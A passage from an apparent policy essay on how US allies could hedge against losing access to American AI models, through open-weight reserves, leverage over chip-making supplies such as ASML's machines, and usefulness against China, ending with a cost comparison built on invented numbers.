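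An ally can reduce the second dependence by keeping models from several countries. Ergo is about three months behind Kimi in ability, but it would still work if relations with China broke down, and Washington could not easily disable a copy already in Europe. Chatham House warns that mixing models requires experts who can make different systems work together, and that it may arouse suspicion in Washington, Beijing and Brussels. The chairmen's recommendations include working with allies on rules for Chinese models, so European governments may soon have to explain to Washington why they keep a reserve of models as protection against it.

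### Supplies the United States needs

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make chips for Nvidia, so American AI companies depend on ASML even if they buy nothing from it. The Dutch government could refuse to license exports of new machines, or stop ASML's engineers from servicing the ones already in use. Other allies have similar advantages. Japan supplies materials for making chips, and South Korea supplies the fast memory that AI chips need.

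This kind of threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one. A minister can suspend an export licence and restore it within days, so the threat lacks the weakness Debouzy saw in weapons that deter their own owner.

The government could impose an embargo in a day, but it would take much longer to have an effect. A chipmaker needs months to install a new machine and get it working well, so refusing to deliver one would hardly reduce the supply of chips in the first year. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and add 5 a month. If the embargo began to slow them only after 12 months, they would already have 160. It could limit further growth but would not reduce that stock. Stopping maintenance on installed machines would do harm sooner, though mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments might have had no part in the quarrel.

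Washington could respond quickly. ASML builds the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and American rules already cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology. If the United States withheld the light sources, ASML could not finish those machines. Both sides would then be keeping equipment from the same chip factories, and Europe would run short of chips along with everyone else.

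In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht called export controls on ASML's machines an appealing "desperation move" for countries that had missed their chance in AI, though perhaps not in the Dutch or European interest. Brookings opposes using such supplies as leverage because it would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It hopes that mutual need will make both sides more restrained. That hope has some basis, but mutual need will restrain the United States only if it believes its allies might use their leverage, and a public promise never to do so would make that harder to believe.

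Chatham House is more willing to call ASML a bargaining chip. It advises countries to find one or two such specialities and keep foreign companies from buying them. It cites as a warning DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss, though many people saw it at the time as a vote of confidence in British technology.

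Most allies have nothing comparable to ASML. If Washington put pressure on Denmark, the Danes would need the Dutch to risk ASML, their most valuable company, on Denmark's behalf. The Danes could doubt that the Dutch would do so, much as de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk a nuclear attack on itself to defend France. The EU could use its anti-coercion instrument to spread the burden among member states, but that procedure takes months.

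### Being useful against China

An ally can also try to discourage a cut-off by helping the United States compete with China. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg described Pax Silica this way, as a group that combines one country's minerals with another's computing power. In Snyder's terms, the United States depends on Europe indirectly, because it has an interest in keeping European factories, markets and research out of China's hands.

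Leicht has developed the idea furthest. In a February 2025 article, he recalled how hard American allies had to work for a share in nuclear weapons and argued that middle powers should contribute something valuable enough to stop Washington from exploiting their dependence. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he wrote that neither shared values nor strategic logic had held alliances together through recent political changes, so they should rest on "hard leverage and mutual dependency". In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball encouraged middle powers to compete in adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. Ball has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which would gain customers if middle powers took the advice.

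An ally that uses American models widely benefits at once and needs no giant data centre, but it becomes both more valuable and more vulnerable. The economist Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, thinks the vulnerability will dominate. To be useful, a model built into a German factory would have to read the factory's designs, prices and correspondence. Once the factory had reorganised around that model, its owner could no longer threaten to leave, and the supplier could demand more of the profit. Caffarra expects contracts to give little protection over time, and compares the promise of shared gains with what happened to European businesses that relied on American search engines and app stores.

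If a model adds 10 to a factory's annual profit and switching to another would cost 30, the supplier can charge almost 10 more a year for three years before switching would save the factory money. If the factory keeps a second model running and can switch for 2, the supplier can raise its price very little. This partly answers Caffarra, because a factory could use American models and still be able to switch. Several American companies also compete for its business, but that would not help if Washington ordered them all to stop supplying it. The factory would then need a model from outside the United States, and the open-weight models she mentions are mostly Chinese.

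Leicht would prefer an integrated supply chain in which each ally does what it is good at. In an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Reed said the question of what to do was fairly easy for Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, and asked him about countries without obvious leverage. Leicht answered that the measures would vary greatly by country, which is realistic but leaves smaller allies without much of a plan. According to guywj, Leicht also suggests that the choice may eventually narrow to managed dependence or an all-out attempt at an independent model.

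Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, starts from the more extreme assumption that American companies will probably develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that the United States could end up producing almost all the world's output. He proposes that middle powers help the United States against China in return for access to its AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refuses, he thinks they should be ready to stop sending it chips and turn to China. Access might be enough to keep them prosperous, because AI still needs factories, workers and local knowledge, most of which are outside the United States.

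Countries that rely on American forces to deter Russia would struggle to make a credible threat to change sides. China might also treat them worse than the United States does. The bargaining power would disappear if the United States gained a decisive AI advantage, because it would no longer need help against China. Davidson therefore proposes a second stage, in which the United States would build its superintelligence to refuse any order to crush other countries. He admits that this would be very hard to verify. A later president might retrain the system or build another, and preventing that could require Americans to give up control of their AI permanently.

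Being useful to the United States also strains an ally's relations with China. An ally that joins American controls may lose Chinese customers or minerals, and could be drawn into a dispute over Taiwan that it would rather avoid. It would gain protection from domination but face a greater risk of entrapment.

### The cost to the alliance

Washington has already considered making allies choose between Pax Silica and other initiatives. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported on 14 August 2026. According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment, and a member could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese organisation for AI cooperation, but the draft did not name China, so an American official could apply the same words to a European and Japanese project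 for a shared AI model. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider pact on economic security. EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared losing some of their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews (*Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). The United States and nine partners then signed a declaration in San Francisco (Alsaidi, *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains*, 2026). In September, Brookings had counted 24 signatories of the original declaration.

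An ally that hedges could therefore lose early access to models, favourable chip licences or a voice in setting standards, but it might also get better terms. Washington has less reason to refuse access to a country with a good model in reserve, just as French progress made Kissinger doubt the value of the computer embargo. *Why the United States Needs Europe* (Bosticco, 2026) argues that Washington should offer allies a stake in new technology and stop exploiting their dependence, because it needs Europe as both a market and a producer.

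### Three weeks and three years without American models

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an ally with an economy of €1,000 billion a year loses every American model at once. This is worse than June 2026, when older models still worked. American models add €20 billion to the ally's output in the first year and, as they improve, would have added €40 billion in the second and €80 billion in the third.

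A three-week cut-off costs an ally with no reserve about €1.2 billion. If the ally has a well-rehearsed open-weight model, it takes a week to switch over and then recovers 80 per cent of the lost value, which reduces the loss to about €0.5 billion. A pooled model that is already running recovers 60 per cent, also after a week.

Over three years, the ally without a reserve loses €140 billion. If it keeps a copy of an open-weight model and never replaces it, the copy produces €16 billion a year, which covers 80 per cent of the loss in the first year but only 20 per cent in the third. If Chinese companies keep publishing better models and the ally has enough chips to run them, it can recover 80 per cent every year. The pooled model also keeps improving, but recovers only 60 per cent.

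| Reserve | Loss over three weeks | Loss over three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | €1.2 billion | €140 billion |
| One open-weight model, never replaced | €0.5 billion | €92 billion |
| Open-weight models, replaced regularly | €0.5 billion | €28 billion |
| Pooled model, already running | €0.7 billion | €56 billion |

Suppose the computers for the open-weight reserve cost €1 billion a year. The reserve saves about €0.6 billion in a three-week cut-off, so cut-offs this short would justify the cost only if they happened more than once a year. In a three-year cut-off, even the copy that the ally never replaces saves €48 billion, so the reserve is worth its cost if the chance of such a cut-off is above about 2 per cent a year.

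The pooled model is harder to justify. If the ally's share costs €5 billion a year, the pooled model is a poor purchase as long as open-weight models keep improving, because the open-weight models are better and cheaper. It becomes valuable if Beijing stops publishing models during the American cut-off. The ally could then use its old copy in the first year and the pooled model in the next two, and save €40 billion more than with the copy alone. That saving would justify the cost only if the chance of losing both suppliers were above one in eight each year.

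An embargo on chip-making machines would achieve little in three weeks. Over three years, it might persuade Washington to end the cut-off after the first year, which would save €120 billion for an ally without a reserve. But if American retaliation costs €10 billion a year for as long as the dispute lasts, the embargo is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 21 per cent chance of success. An ally with a good reserve would have less to gain from the embargo and could wait longer before trying it.

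Being useful to Washington makes a cut-off less likely. If it reduces the chance of a three-year cut-off from 4 to 2 per cent a year, it is worth €2.8 billion a year to an ally without a reserve. The ally would still lose overall if joining American controls cost it more than that each year in trade with China.

These results depend heavily on how fast American models improve. If the models' value stayed at €20 billion a year, the three-year loss without a reserve would be €60 billion, and the copy that the ally never replaced would reduce that loss to €12 billion. If their value grew tenfold each year, to €200 billion and then €2,000 billion, the same copy would still save only €48 billion of a loss of more than €2,200 billion.
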